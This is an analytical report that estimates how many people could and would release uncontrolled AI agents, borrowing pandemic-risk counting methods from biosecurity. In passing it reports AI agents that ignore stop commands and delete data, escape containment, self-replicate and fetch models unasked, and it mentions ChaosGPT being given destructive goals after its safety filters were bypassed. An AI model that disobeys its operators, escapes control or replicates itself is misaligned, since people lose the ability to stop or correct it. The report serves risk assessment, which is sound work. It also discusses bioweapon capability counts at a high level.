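# Estimating how many people are both able and willing to release autonomous AI agents

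## What is being counted, and the basic calculation

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Most agents work for somebody who can correct them or switch them off, but a person could also release one that nobody can correct or switch off. One can estimate how often this will happen by estimating how many people have the skill and the means to do it, and how many of those people would go ahead. Biosecurity researchers estimate in much the same way how many people might cause a pandemic with an engineered virus.

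*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, writes that "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough once a recipe for such a system is generally accessible. How many such people exist, if any, is a separate question.

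### Agents, open weights and release

The model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet through an interface called an API. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it outside the developer's control. These are called open-weight models.

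A developer that hosts its model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close an account, which stops any agent that depends on that account, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about this difference in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The median respondent expected less risk of worms from a model behind an API with safeguards than from an unrestricted open-weight model. Respondents also noted that the safeguards would mainly hold back less skilled attackers, since sophisticated ones could probably get round them.

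In this report, releasing an agent means knowingly setting it running while intending, or accepting the risk, that nobody will be able to direct it or stop it. This excludes accidents but includes people who see the danger and go ahead anyway. The definition doesn't require harm, so an agent instructed to help as many people as possible would count if nobody could switch it off.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how, a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to "destroy humanity" and "attain immortality". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets. Despite its malicious instructions, ChaosGPT was probably not a release in the sense used here, because it ran on a hosted model that OpenAI could have cut off. The episode is some evidence that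 people will give an agent a destructive goal, but weaker evidence that they will give up the ability to shut it down.

A person is able if they have the skill, model access, computing power and money that a specified kind of release requires. A person is willing if, given the ability, they would carry out such a release within a stated period, whether from malice, conviction, profit or carelessness. Bengio also distinguishes ability from willingness. He writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the technical skills and means to build one on purpose. He thinks violent motives do little damage on that scale today because they are fairly rare and individuals generally lack the means. An accessible recipe for a rogue AI would give more people the means without changing their motives.

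### Escapes, mistakes and ordinary crime

An agent may escape its developer's control without anyone deciding to release it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes an agent that escapes its original environment and acquires resources for itself. The study profiles the agent, rather than a person, as the threat actor. How often this happens depends on how models behave and how well developers contain them, so a count of willing people cannot predict it.

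The count also excludes mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported the case of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave as intended. Her own agent began deleting her emails in bulk, although she had told it not to act without her approval, and it ignored repeated instructions to stop until she shut it down. Even if the owner of such an agent forgot it on a rented server and it kept running with nobody in charge, that would not be a release, because nobody had knowingly accepted the risk. Whether an incident is a mistake or a careless release depends on what the person knew, which outsiders can rarely establish. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, describes some people deploying a capable open model "with insufficient safeguards" and others releasing it on purpose. Some of the first group would be releasers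 and some would merely be negligent, so anyone making an estimate has to state how they classify them.

A fraudster who has an agent write phishing emails, reads the replies and picks the next targets is in control throughout, so this is ordinary crime and belongs in a different estimate. Cases are harder to classify when an agent earns money for somebody who cannot stop it. In Ånestrand's scenario, 70% of uncontrolled agents exist to make money, and most of them pay into anonymous accounts that belong to whoever deployed them. He still classifies them as "rogue" because they operate beyond anyone's control. An estimate could use the criterion from *AI Warning Signs*, a question on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. Under that criterion, an AI system that sends data back to a human still counts as self-replicating without control, unless it needs an intentional signal from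 its operator to go on replicating.

### From people to releases

The basic calculation multiplies three quantities:

**λ = N × w × f**

N is the number of people able to carry out a release of the stated kind. The yearly rate of willingness, w, is the share of those people who become willing in a given year. The follow-through rate, f, is the share of able and willing people who attempt a release. Multiplying the three gives λ (lambda), the expected number of releases a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people are able, one in 10,000 of them becomes willing each year, and one in ten of those follows through. Then λ = 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 release a year.

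The rate w has to describe the able people, who may differ from the general public. If people with the skill tend to have steady jobs and much to lose, a rate taken from the whole population will be too high for them, but it will be too low if wanting to release an agent leads people to acquire the skill. The formula also assumes that each person makes only one release and that every attempt succeeds, because an able person by definition has what a release requires. If many attempts would fail, the calculation needs a fourth factor for the share that succeed.

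N is a stock, the number of people at a given moment, and λ is a flow, the number of events in a period. The rate w, whose unit is "per year", converts N into λ. Without that unit, "ten people are able and willing" can be misread as ten releases a year. If each of the ten would act once at some point in the next decade, λ is one release a year. N may jump in a day when a developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, but the releases that follow may take months.

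The number of uncontrolled agents running at any moment is a second stock, separate from these. If agents do not copy themselves, and releases and shutdowns are in balance, this number equals λ times an agent's average lifetime. Ten releases a year of agents that last two days give an average of 0.05 agents running at once. If the agents last two years, the same ten releases give 20. If agents do copy themselves, this formula no longer holds, since one release could produce thousands of agents. Ånestrand's scenario has about 100,000 uncontrolled agents by November 2026, a total that either ten people or ten thousand could have started.

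### The chance of at least one

If one release could be enough to do lasting damage, the chance that any release happens at all may matter more than the average number. It follows from λ in a few steps. Let each of the N able people have the same small chance p = w × f of carrying out a release this year, and let them act independently. The chance that a given person does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. For small p this is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is the constant 2.718…, and Np is just λ. The chance of at least one release is what remains:

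**P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λ)**

| Expected releases a year (λ) | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Average gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1% | about 10% | 100 years |
| 1 | about 63% | over 99.99% | 1 year |
| 10 | over 99.99% | practically 100% | about 5 weeks |

When λ is small, the chance of at least one release in a year is almost equal to λ. An average of one release a year still leaves a 37% chance of a year with none, because some years have two or three. When λ is above about five, the chance of at least one release is so close to 100% that it is practically the same for ten releases a year as for a thousand, so λ is the number to report.

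Rearranging the formula gives the expected number of events for a given probability, λ = −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. In April 2025 the small Manifold market gave an 82% chance that an AI system would copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. Over the roughly four years and eight months remaining, that implies an average of 1.7 events, or a little under 0.4 a year. The market counts accidents as well as intentional releases, so if the 82% is right, the rate of deliberate releases that reach 50 devices must be lower.

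The weakest assumption here is that releases are independent. Halstead and Righetti restrict their model to the first major attack of a year because a first attack could prompt better defences or inspire copycats. Copycats would cluster the releases. If every original release led to four imitations, an average of one release a year (λ = 1) would mean one cluster of five every five years on average, and the chance of at least one release in a given year would fall from 63% to 18%.

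### How the definition changes the result

The values of N, w and f have no meaning until the event is defined, and a small change in the definition can change all three. In one kind of release, a hobbyist rents a server, pays a few days in advance, starts an agent on an open-weight model and throws away the password. The agent runs until the credit runs out. In another kind, the agent sustains itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists what this requires: the agent must make money, use it to obtain more computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and change approach when a strategy fails. It need not be able to steal its weights from a developer, because it may already have access to them, as any agent released with an open-weight model would.

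The values below are illustrations, with no evidence behind any single number.

| | Hobbyist's short-lived agent | Self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| People able (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Willing each year (w) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Follow-through (f) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected releases a year (λ) | 500 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | practically 100% | about 1% |

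The two results differ by a factor of 50,000. Most of the gap comes from ability, because few people could assemble an agent that earns enough to cover its costs and survives attempts to remove it. Willingness adds to the gap, because curiosity or a joke is enough motive for a short experiment that ends by itself, while fewer people would start something they could never undo. The difference in willingness might be smaller than the table shows, or even reversed, since someone who wants income or destruction has little use for an agent that stops running after three days. Follow-through drops because a project of several months leaves more time to give up. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether uncontrolled releases are routine or rare, because each was thinking of a different column.

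### What estimates exist

As of October 2026 there appears to be no published estimate of how many people are both able and willing to release an uncontrolled AI agent, or of how many such releases to expect in a year. The available numbers measure related quantities. Ånestrand counts agents. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers AI systems with goals of their own and little oversight. It holds that none yet truly exist and expects relatively few, because there is no clear justification for building them and the risks are plain. That is a reason to expect low average willingness, but it does not show how many exceptions there will be among a very large number of people. The best-known probabilities in the field are for catastrophe, which a release might or might not cause. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei,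 the head of the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who also said that anybody estimating such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

Halstead and Righetti come closest. They study computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine unaided, and focus on those that wipe or encrypt data. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate the probability that its members are capable of such an attack and the probability that at least one member would launch it within a year if able. Multiplying the two gives the class's yearly chance of attack, p. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then 1 − ∏(1 − p), where ∏ means "multiply together for all classes". This is the same calculation as on the previous pages, but with classes in place of individuals.

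Their small survey suggested that there are about a million hobbyist hackers. The median expert put the chance of at least one willing attacker among them at 90%, while the median forecaster and the two authors put it at 99%. These probabilities correspond to averages of 2.3 and 4.6 willing hobbyists a year, or roughly two to five per million. Near 100%, a small change in the probability changes the average considerably, so 99.9% instead of 99% would give 6.9. Only four experts and 13 forecasters answered in the round that produced these medians.

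The figures do not carry over directly to AI agents. Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that can change their own code after release, which are the kind most like an agent, and people willing to destroy strangers' data may not be willing to release an agent, or vice versa. Their model also has no separate term for the number of people in each class (N), and they write in a footnote that including one might have been preferable. The model includes that number in the willingness estimate, so doubling the number of able hobbyists barely changes a probability that is already 99%, whereas it would double λ if N were a separate factor.

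## How biosecurity researchers count people who could cause a pandemic

Biosecurity researchers often begin by estimating how many people could make a dangerous virus, and then ask how often one of them would release it.

### Counting doctorates

In December 2021, the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt estimated how many people could make a pandemic virus. The estimate appears in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He needed it because he opposed research to find out which animal viruses could cause pandemics, and he argued that publishing such a finding would give a weapon to everyone able to make the virus.

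Esvelt started with the more than two million people worldwide who had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or a related field over the previous 30 years. He assumed that one in 20 had any training in growing mammalian cells, and that one in 20 of those had enough skill and practice to make a virus by following published instructions.

**2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000**

He added that there might be about as many research technicians and students with the same ability, which would bring the total to around 10,000. The number of doctorates comes from OECD records, but both fractions are assumptions, and he seems to have meant them to be cautious. If both were one in ten, the count would be 20,000.

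In *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Esvelt said that at least 30,000 people could make an influenza virus from scratch. His earlier paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), shows how to reach a figure of that size. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. Esvelt estimated that at least three times as many scientists in larger fields, such as bioengineering, also work with viruses and could follow instructions for making one, and that the United States trains about a third of all such scientists.

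**(2,500 + 7,500) × 3 = 30,000**

Esvelt's estimate rose sixfold in a year mainly because he changed his method. In 2021 he started with all life scientists and narrowed them down, and in 2022 he started with specialists and worked outwards. The tasks also differ a little, since the 30,000 need only be able to follow the most straightforward instructions.

According to Esvelt, nobody could yet cause a pandemic in this way, because nobody knew of a virus likely to start one. He counts the people who would gain that ability on the day somebody published such a virus. In the basic calculation, N would rise from zero to several thousand that day.

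### What one case can support

In the Asterisk interview, Esvelt put the chance that someone would make and release a newly identified pandemic virus at 0.5% to 3% a year. He said this was hard to judge because he knew of only one person, Seiichi Endo, who would "definitely" have done it with today's knowledge. Endo, a virologist with graduate training from Kyoto University, joined the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme in 1990 and reportedly tried to obtain the Ebola virus before his arrest in 1995.

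Esvelt does not explain in the interview how he got from one man to a yearly rate. The simplest way is to divide one case by the number of years in which such a person could have appeared. A reasonable start for modern biotechnology is 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. One case in the 47 years from then to 2022 is about 2% a year, which is within his range. But the rate depends on which start date we choose. Counting from 1990, when Endo began his programme, gives 3%. Counting from 2002, when scientists first made a virus from synthetic DNA, gives no cases, because the police had arrested Endo seven years earlier.

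Even with the start date settled, one case is compatible with very different rates. If the true average were 0.05 such people in 47 years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing at least one. If it were 4.7, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no more than one. Dividing both averages by 47 gives a 90% interval of about 0.1% to 10% a year. The top of that interval is roughly 90 times the bottom. The top of Esvelt's range is six times the bottom, so his range is too narrow unless he had other reasons for it.

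It is also unclear whether Endo should count as someone able and willing to cause a pandemic. He is good evidence that a trained virologist can want to kill on a large scale, but weaker evidence that such a person can succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Aum failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to the nerve gas sarin. Esvelt would reply that the weapons available to Endo had to be produced in bulk and spread over a large area, which a contagious virus would not require. This is plausible, but it means counting Endo for what he would have done if he had had access to such a virus. Other people might then count as well. Esvelt himself wonders whether Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, would study virology if he were young today, and counting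 Kaczynski would double the rate.

The 2% is a yearly rate for the whole world. Dividing it by 30,000 able people gives about one in 1.5 million per person. But far fewer people had the relevant skill in Endo's time, so the rate per person may have been higher then. Anyone who keeps the world's rate at 2% while the number of able people grows assumes that the newcomers add no risk.

A single case leaves the rate very uncertain, but it is enough to support Esvelt's policy, provided that Endo counts at all. Natural pandemics that kill a million people or more occur three or four times a century, and Esvelt thinks nature holds at least 100 times as many viruses capable of causing one. By his reckoning, finding one such virus and permanently keeping it away from people would prevent about a hundredth of a pandemic. If publishing it creates a 1% chance of release each year, it will cause one pandemic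 per century on average. The harm would outweigh the benefit unless the chance of release fell to about 0.01% a year, which is a tenth of the lower end of the interval above.

### Sotos's model and Cooper's

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) combines the same two factors in a formula. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to know how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it, and whether this could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. He writes E for the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and P for the chance that each one uses those means in a given year. In the notation of the basic calculation, E is N, P is w × f, and E × P is λ.

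If everyone acts independently and the first use ends civilisation, the chance of surviving for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point by which half of all such civilisations would have ended. For small P the result simplifies:

**median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)**

The 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up slightly.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for publications on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The 585,004 publications listed about 1.56 million different author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more. Sotos calls this count a maximum, because some authors publish under more than one name. Using several names could also make the count too low, since a person with three papers under each of two names would not be counted at all.

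A more serious difficulty is that someone who writes papers about genetic techniques may not be able to build a weapon with them. Sotos accepts that the number of people who engineer organisms is "certainly far smaller" than the number who write such papers. He counts the writers to estimate how many people could exploit a technique that nobody has yet discovered. His E is therefore six times Esvelt's larger count and 36 times the smaller one.

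Sotos has no data for P, so he tries different values. These are the results for two of them with E at 179,765:

| Yearly chance per person (P) | Expected uses a year (E × P) | Median survival | Time until the risk reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 0.018 | about 39 years | about 3 years |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.00018 | about 3,900 years | about 285 years |

The evidence favours neither row, yet their median survival times differ by a factor of 100. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the average person in this group would need a yearly chance of ending it of no more than about one in 260 million. That rate is too small to measure by watching 180,000 people, because they would take about 1,400 years to accumulate 260 million person-years.

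The formula also holds E constant. Sotos calculates that if E grows by 2% a year, the median of 39 years falls to 29, and the median of 3,900 years falls to about 220. After 220 years of such growth, there would be 14 million able people, and he warns that exponential growth gives nonsensical results if it continues for too long.

Some of Sotos's assumptions make the model too pessimistic, since every use succeeds completely and nobody develops a defence after a near miss. But giving everyone the same P makes it too optimistic. Sotos points out that a person might learn the technique specifically in order to use it, and that person's P would be close to 1. If one of the 179,765 people were like this and nobody else would ever act, the average P would be about 5.6 in a million. The formula would then give a median survival of a little over eight months and a 37% chance of lasting the year,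 even though civilisation would be almost certain to end within the year.

Sotos generalised a model that Cooper published in 2013, in which everyone is able to cause a pandemic. As Sotos summarises it, Cooper assumed a population of ten billion growing at 2% a year, in which each person has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a biological agent that kills half of humanity on average. The population took an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000 people.

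If each of ten billion people had a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking each year, they would carry out 1,000 attacks in the first year, and ten attacks that each killed half of humanity would leave only a thousandth of it. The population can last for thousands of years only because potential attackers die along with everyone else. When about 300,000 people are left, an attack comes about every 33 years, which is nearly long enough for a population growing at 2% a year to double. Humanity would presumably be a small remnant like this for most of the 8,000 years. The skill requirement greatly lowers the attack rate. With Sotos's E in place of the whole population, the same P gives one attack every 56 years.

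### Replacing a yes or no with a probability

Esvelt and Sotos sort people into those who are able and those who are not. Righetti instead groups people by education and estimates each group's chance of success. He covers individuals and teams of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He starts with those who could afford the equipment, which experts price at $10,000 to $100,000. He then estimates how many would succeed in a working laboratory, and how many of those would also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

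| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Bachelors in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Succeed in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Then overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Able (product of the rows above) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
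| Expected attempts a year | 0.006 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

Multiplying the best guesses gives about 97,500 able people and 0.008 attempts a year. Righetti also ran simulations that drew each input from a range. They gave 89,000 able people (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000) and a yearly chance of an attempt of about 1% (90% interval 0.1% to 8%). He puts the chance that a successful release would kill more than 10,000 people at about 20%, so the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15%. The median estimate among his eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) was 0.1%.

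The PhDs are a fifth of the able people in the table but account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts. Righetti gives them the highest rate of intent because they know such an attack is possible and have a better chance of succeeding, which makes trying more attractive. Applying one rate to everybody would understate their share of the attempts.

On laboratory success alone, 20% of 150,000 PhDs is 30,000 people, and Righetti's interval for this group is 4,000 to 100,000. Esvelt's later count is also 30,000. The agreement is limited evidence for the figure, because both estimates start from American doctorates and multiply by roughly three to cover the world.

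### Hands-on skill

Critics of such counts say that written instructions do not convey the skill needed to follow them. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about this. Some thought even someone with a PhD in laboratory biology would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most beginners could succeed with online courses. The sceptics pointed out that a procedure that works in one laboratory usually needs adjusting in another, that researchers often do not write down what they learn from adjusting it, and that new students take months to master a procedure even under supervision.

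However, much of the evidence that unwritten skill matters comes from weapons programmes and laboratories of the 1980s and 1990s, and the techniques have become simpler since. The US National Academies concluded in 2018 that a person with "relatively common" laboratory skills could make a known virus. Esvelt adds that scientists now write detailed instructions so that others can do without unwritten knowledge. He cites research showing that a typical advance in biotechnology reaches other laboratories in a year, undergraduates and people of moderate skill in five years, and high school students in 12 or 13.

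Those figures show that techniques spread, but students usually learn them in equipped laboratories, with help from teachers and colleagues. Someone planning a mass killing would lack much of that support, so the figures probably overstate how quickly a solitary attacker could learn. When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public experiment that had measured how well non-experts do at this kind of laboratory work, so he had to rely on opinions, which varied widely. One panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success, whereas his own survey implied about 11% for PhDs.

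The survey figure is lower partly because it accounts for people who give up. Righetti uses terrorist plots, a survey and other evidence to estimate that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to put in one month, 32% would still be working after three months, 16% after six months and 8% after a year. A person who could succeed in two years but would quit after three months will never succeed, so ability is hard to separate from determination. In the basic calculation, people who give up should reduce either N or the follow-through rate, but not both.

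### Why there are so few attacks

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are exceedingly rare. This is surprising if tens of thousands of people are able to make a virus. The researcher David Manheim told the publication that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". The possible answers lead to very different forecasts.

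In the literature that Righetti reviews, the most common explanation for why terrorists rarely attempt biological attacks is that the attacks are difficult. If that is right, the historical record will become a poor guide to future attacks as the work gets easier. But perhaps hardly anyone wants to cause a pandemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which they can get with a bomb or an assassination, and a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. If people are held back by a lack of motive, making the work easier would add few attacks.

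That pattern has exceptions. Some doomsday cults and ecological extremists want most of humanity dead, and a person acting alone may have no supporters to protect. Righetti also reports that several of his interviewees considered an attempt plausible about once in a generation, even though nearly all thought the motive exceptionally rare.

Esvelt explains the lack of credible attempts differently. He told an interviewer that nobody had yet had a virus capable of causing a pandemic. If he is right, the historical record neither supports nor contradicts his estimate, since no attacks would have occurred whatever the rate of intent. Righetti, however, thinks there is a substantial chance that some known virus would be suitable, in which case the absence of attacks is at least weak evidence that few people want to carry one out.

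Some attempts may also be missing from the record. American police forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop, and they may choose to keep cases quiet. For ricin, a poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to believed more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents. They offered no public data, and a poison that anyone can extract from a plant may attract far more people than a virus would. But if the same ratio held for viruses, a rate of 1% a year would become 30%.

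The record would be weak evidence even if it were complete. At Righetti's rate of 1% a year, there is a 74% chance of no attempt in 30 years. The rate would have to be about 10% a year for that chance to fall to one in twenty. The absence of attacks is therefore good evidence against a rate of one every few years, but it barely helps distinguish one a century from one every thousand years.

### Groups and states

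A count of able individuals leaves out people who could succeed only as a team, by combining skills that no single member has. Righetti explicitly excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Endo, on whom Esvelt's rate of intent depends, was a member of Aum, so Righetti's estimate does not cover attackers like him. Sotos allows E to include coalitions and states, but counts only individual authors when he estimates it.

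Righetti replies that his figure is a lower bound for the total risk, and that he chose individuals because they are among the least capable attackers today and so have the most to gain from better tools. Working alone can also make an attacker harder to catch. In one study he cites, lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. It is unclear how active they were during that time.

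Esvelt argues that powerful countries have little use for a weapon that spreads slowly and kills their own citizens, and that others can deter them. He estimates that fewer than 15 powerful nations and fewer than ten rogue states are interested in such viruses, compared with more than 1,000 extremists who would use them for threats and more than 1,000 "zealots" who want mass death. But he acknowledges that the Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, so strategic interest does not always stop states from developing biological weapons. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found that many weak attackers are more dangerous as a class than a few strong ones, though Montague (2023) stresses their caveat that one exceptionally hard step in an attack could reverse this.

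Esvelt's figures also show why researchers cannot treat willingness and skill as unrelated. If exactly 1,000 zealots were scattered at random among eight billion people, the expected number among 30,000 skilled virus-makers would be 0.004. Endo's case is much less surprising if some people who want mass death seek out the training, or if violent groups recruit scientists. Most of the danger would then come from the connection between willingness and skill, which cannot be worked out from either number alone.

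### What carries over to software

The same basic structure applies to AI agents. N jumps suddenly on the day an open-weight model is released, as it does when information about a virus is published. The step from publication to ability is shorter in software, because a person who has downloaded a model needs only a computer or a rented server, rather than the laboratory needed to make a virus.

Doctorates and scientific papers are much less useful for counting programmers, because many skilled programmers have no relevant degree and have never published a paper. Unwritten skill is also likely to be a weaker barrier than in biology. A programmer can rehearse a release on their own machine, find out within minutes what went wrong, and try again. If it works, others can run the same code without learning how to write it, whereas in biology each person has to learn to do the work by hand. The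 number of people able to release an AI agent could therefore grow far faster than the number of trained people, especially if the AI model itself can do some of the work.

Righetti's drop-out rates may be a reasonable guide to how many people would follow through on releasing a self-sustaining agent, but not on releasing a short-lived one that a hobbyist could start in an afternoon.

The rate of intent applies least well to AI agents. Endo wanted to kill large numbers of people, whereas a person can release an agent for money, out of curiosity or because they believe it should be free. A rate based on would-be mass murderers covers only the malicious part of w, and it may not fit even that part, since someone who wants to spread a disease may have no interest in AI. Sotos's P is closer in scope because it includes greed and folly as well as hatred. But P also includes accidents, and his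 E could include intelligent machines. Neither belongs in a count of deliberate releases by people.

Sotos stops his calculation at the first use because he assumes it would end civilization. Most releases of AI agents would probably end when the money ran out or a hosting company closed the account, and others would follow, so the expected number of releases a year is more useful than a median survival time. Small, failed releases could also provide evidence about willingness with far less harm than in biology, where researchers still argue about one man arrested in 1995.

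## Counting the people with the skill and the means

Doctorates are a poor guide to programming skill, so an estimate of N for AI agents has to start from rougher figures, such as the number of people who write software or the number of computers running an agent program. The most useful figure depends on how demanding the release is.

### Three skill tiers

It helps to sort possible releasers into three skill tiers by the most demanding release each could carry out. Each person belongs to only one tier, so the tiers can be added without counting anyone twice.

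People in tier 1 can start a ready-made agent on a hosted model. They need to install a program, open an account with a model provider and type an instruction, but they do not need to understand how the agent works. This is rarely a release in the full sense, because the provider can close the account, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. But some may attempt a release without realising that the provider can do this, and many could learn to do more.

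People in tier 2 can run an open-weight model on their own machine or a rented one, connect it to tools and leave it working. No model provider sees what the agent does. A company that rents out the machine can still switch it off, but is less likely than a model provider to notice a reason to, because it does not process the agent's requests. Someone who runs the agent on a home computer can unplug it, so owning suitable hardware makes it easier to learn how to run an agent but is not enough for a release.

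People in tier 3 can build an agent meant to keep itself funded and running while others try to stop it. They need to know about AI models, computer security, payments, and how to keep a service running unattended. Few people know all of this. A small team could pool its knowledge, so a count of individuals who know it all will miss some releasers, as it does in biology.

### Developers and security workers

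The broadest group to start from is everyone who writes software. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025) estimates that there were 48.4 million such people in the third quarter of 2025, based on surveys each covering more than 10,000 developers, employment statistics and activity on programming websites. The company avoids page views, downloads and internet addresses because a developer who uses several machines and browsers could be counted more than once.

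Even careful counts of professional developers disagree. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* gives about 19.6 million in 2024. Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports SlashData's figure of 36.5 million at the start of 2025. The dates differ by a year at most, and SlashData's total grew by only about 10% in that year, so most of the gap must come from whom each company counts as a professional.

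Both figures are far too high as a measure of tier 2, because many developers build websites or phone apps and have never run an AI model themselves. The figures also leave out people who can run a model but would not call themselves developers, such as some system administrators, scientists and students. This omitted group is probably much smaller than the group of developers who have never run a model, though it is likely to grow as agent programs become easier to install.

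The security workforce looks like a closer match for tier 3. According to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*, 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity in 2024. But that total includes managers, auditors and policy writers, who might not know how to keep a program running on a hostile network, and many of the technical staff know little about AI. When ISC2, the professional body behind the 2024 figure, surveyed 16,029 practitioners and managers for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), 41% named AI as a skill their teams needed, more than named any other. The workforce figure also omits hobbyists and criminals, who may have more practice at evading removal than most people employed to defend networks.

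### Installed agents and downloaded models

One can also count the agents that people are already running, rather than the people who might be able to run one. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can read its owner's email, manage a calendar and carry out other tasks on a computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it became popular at the end of January 2026. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it was installed millions of times within days, and that hobbyists bought so many Mac Minis to run their agents around the clock that the computers sold out.

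Censys, a company that scans the internet, gives a firmer but much smaller number in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. It found 21,639 copies open to the public internet on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that another company, SecurityScorecard, had counted more than 135,000, a sharp jump from counts published earlier the same day. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March. These figures come from different methods, so the rise from 21,639 to 500,000 partly reflects how thoroughly each company searched.

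A scan finds only the agents that their owners left exposed to the internet. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a protected connection for anyone who wants to reach it from elsewhere. Censys cannot detect agents set up in either way. The owners it misses are, on average, more competent, and they matter most for tiers 2 and 3. A scan can also overcount people, because one person may run several copies. Nor does it show whether an agent depends on a hosted model or an open-weight one, so it cannot separate tier 1 from tier 2.

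Download counts are even harder to convert into a number of people. In February 2026 the Openclaw Newsletter listed 909,000 weekly downloads of OpenClaw from npm, a service that distributes JavaScript software, and 1,768 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, an installer used mainly on Macs. At a steady rate, npm downloads would total 3.9 million over 30 days, about 2,200 times the Homebrew figure. Automated systems inflate the npm figure because they often download a package again when they rebuild software, while the Homebrew figure leaves out everyone who installed OpenClaw another way.

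Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people have downloaded an open-weight model. Total downloads would be a poor substitute, since a company may download one model to hundreds of servers, and a class of students may share a single copy. Software also downloads models without a person asking for them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents fetched a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it.

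Better figures exist for models that people have modified to remove their training to refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies that are easier to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 producers made them, though some may have more than one account. The search relied on keywords and an AI classifier, so it will have missed some models and wrongly included others.

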